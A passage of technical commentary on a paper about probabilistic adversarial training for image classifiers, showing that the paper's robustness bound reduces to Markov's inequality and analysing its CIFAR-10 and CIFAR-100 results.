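Adversarial examples lie where both distributions are high, so the idea is to train the classifier to push them apart. The target is probabilistic robustness, the probability that the classifier correctly labels an image drawn from q. This again makes a random perturbation the adversary. Their Theorem 2 states that

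probability of an error under q ≤ [ln Z − H(q) − KL(q‖v)]/γ

Z is the constant that makes v add up to 1, H(q) = −E_q[ln q] is the entropy of q, and γ is the smallest value of cℓ on any image that the classifier gets wrong.

The divergence disappears once we write it out. Since ln v = cℓ − ln Z,

KL(q‖v) = E_q[ln q − ln v] = −H(q) − c × E_q[ℓ] + ln Z

The numerator in the theorem is therefore just c × E_q[ℓ]. The constant c cancels against the one in γ, which leaves

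probability of an error under q ≤ E_q[ℓ]/(smallest loss on an error)

This is Markov's inequality. If every error has at least a certain loss, the average loss limits how often errors can happen. For cross-entropy, each error again has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss under random noise is 0.1, at most about 14% of the perturbations can fool the classifier. The paper's appendix contains the same identity for the numerator.

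If the loss rises only on images that q never produces, KL(q‖v) and ln Z rise by the same amount and the bound stays the same. Because the two increases cancel, the loss on those images has no effect, although Zhang and colleagues describe the ln Z term as a penalty on vulnerability elsewhere in the input space. Maximising their objective exactly would mean ordinary training on images with random noise.

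Their practical method instead draws training images from the product of q and v, which favours images that are both close to the original and hard to classify. It then weights each image by e^{−0.001ℓ}. An image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of 0, so the method is close to unweighted adversarial training with a randomised attack.

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18. The attack has a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, and the last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two noise scales.

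| Training | Clean | 20-step attack | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 87.16% | 0.01% | 88.88% | 59.91% |
| Adversarial, gradient descent | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Some noise figures exceed the clean accuracy, so they presumably cover only images that the network labels correctly without noise. Probabilistic adversarial training had the highest probabilistic robustness in all 16 combinations of two datasets, two networks and four noise scales. But its accuracy under the 20-step attack was 5 to 15 percentage points below that of adversarial training with gradient descent.

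The weights probably contribute little to these gains. Removing them lowered robustness at scale 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% for the larger network on CIFAR-100, but made almost no difference for the ResNet-18 (59.78% with weights, 59.83% without). The paper gives one figure per setting, so differences between training runs could explain the larger change.

The network trained on one-step attacks shows most clearly that robustness to random noise can be a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who searches for a damaging perturbation. It withstands 88.88% of random perturbations at scale 0.1 but almost none of the 20-step attacks, although their budget is only 0.031. Even if the 88.88% counts only images the network classified correctly without noise, its accuracy is at least 77% under noise and 0.01% under attack. The total variation distance between the noisy and attacked images, each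 paired with its label, is therefore at least about 0.77.
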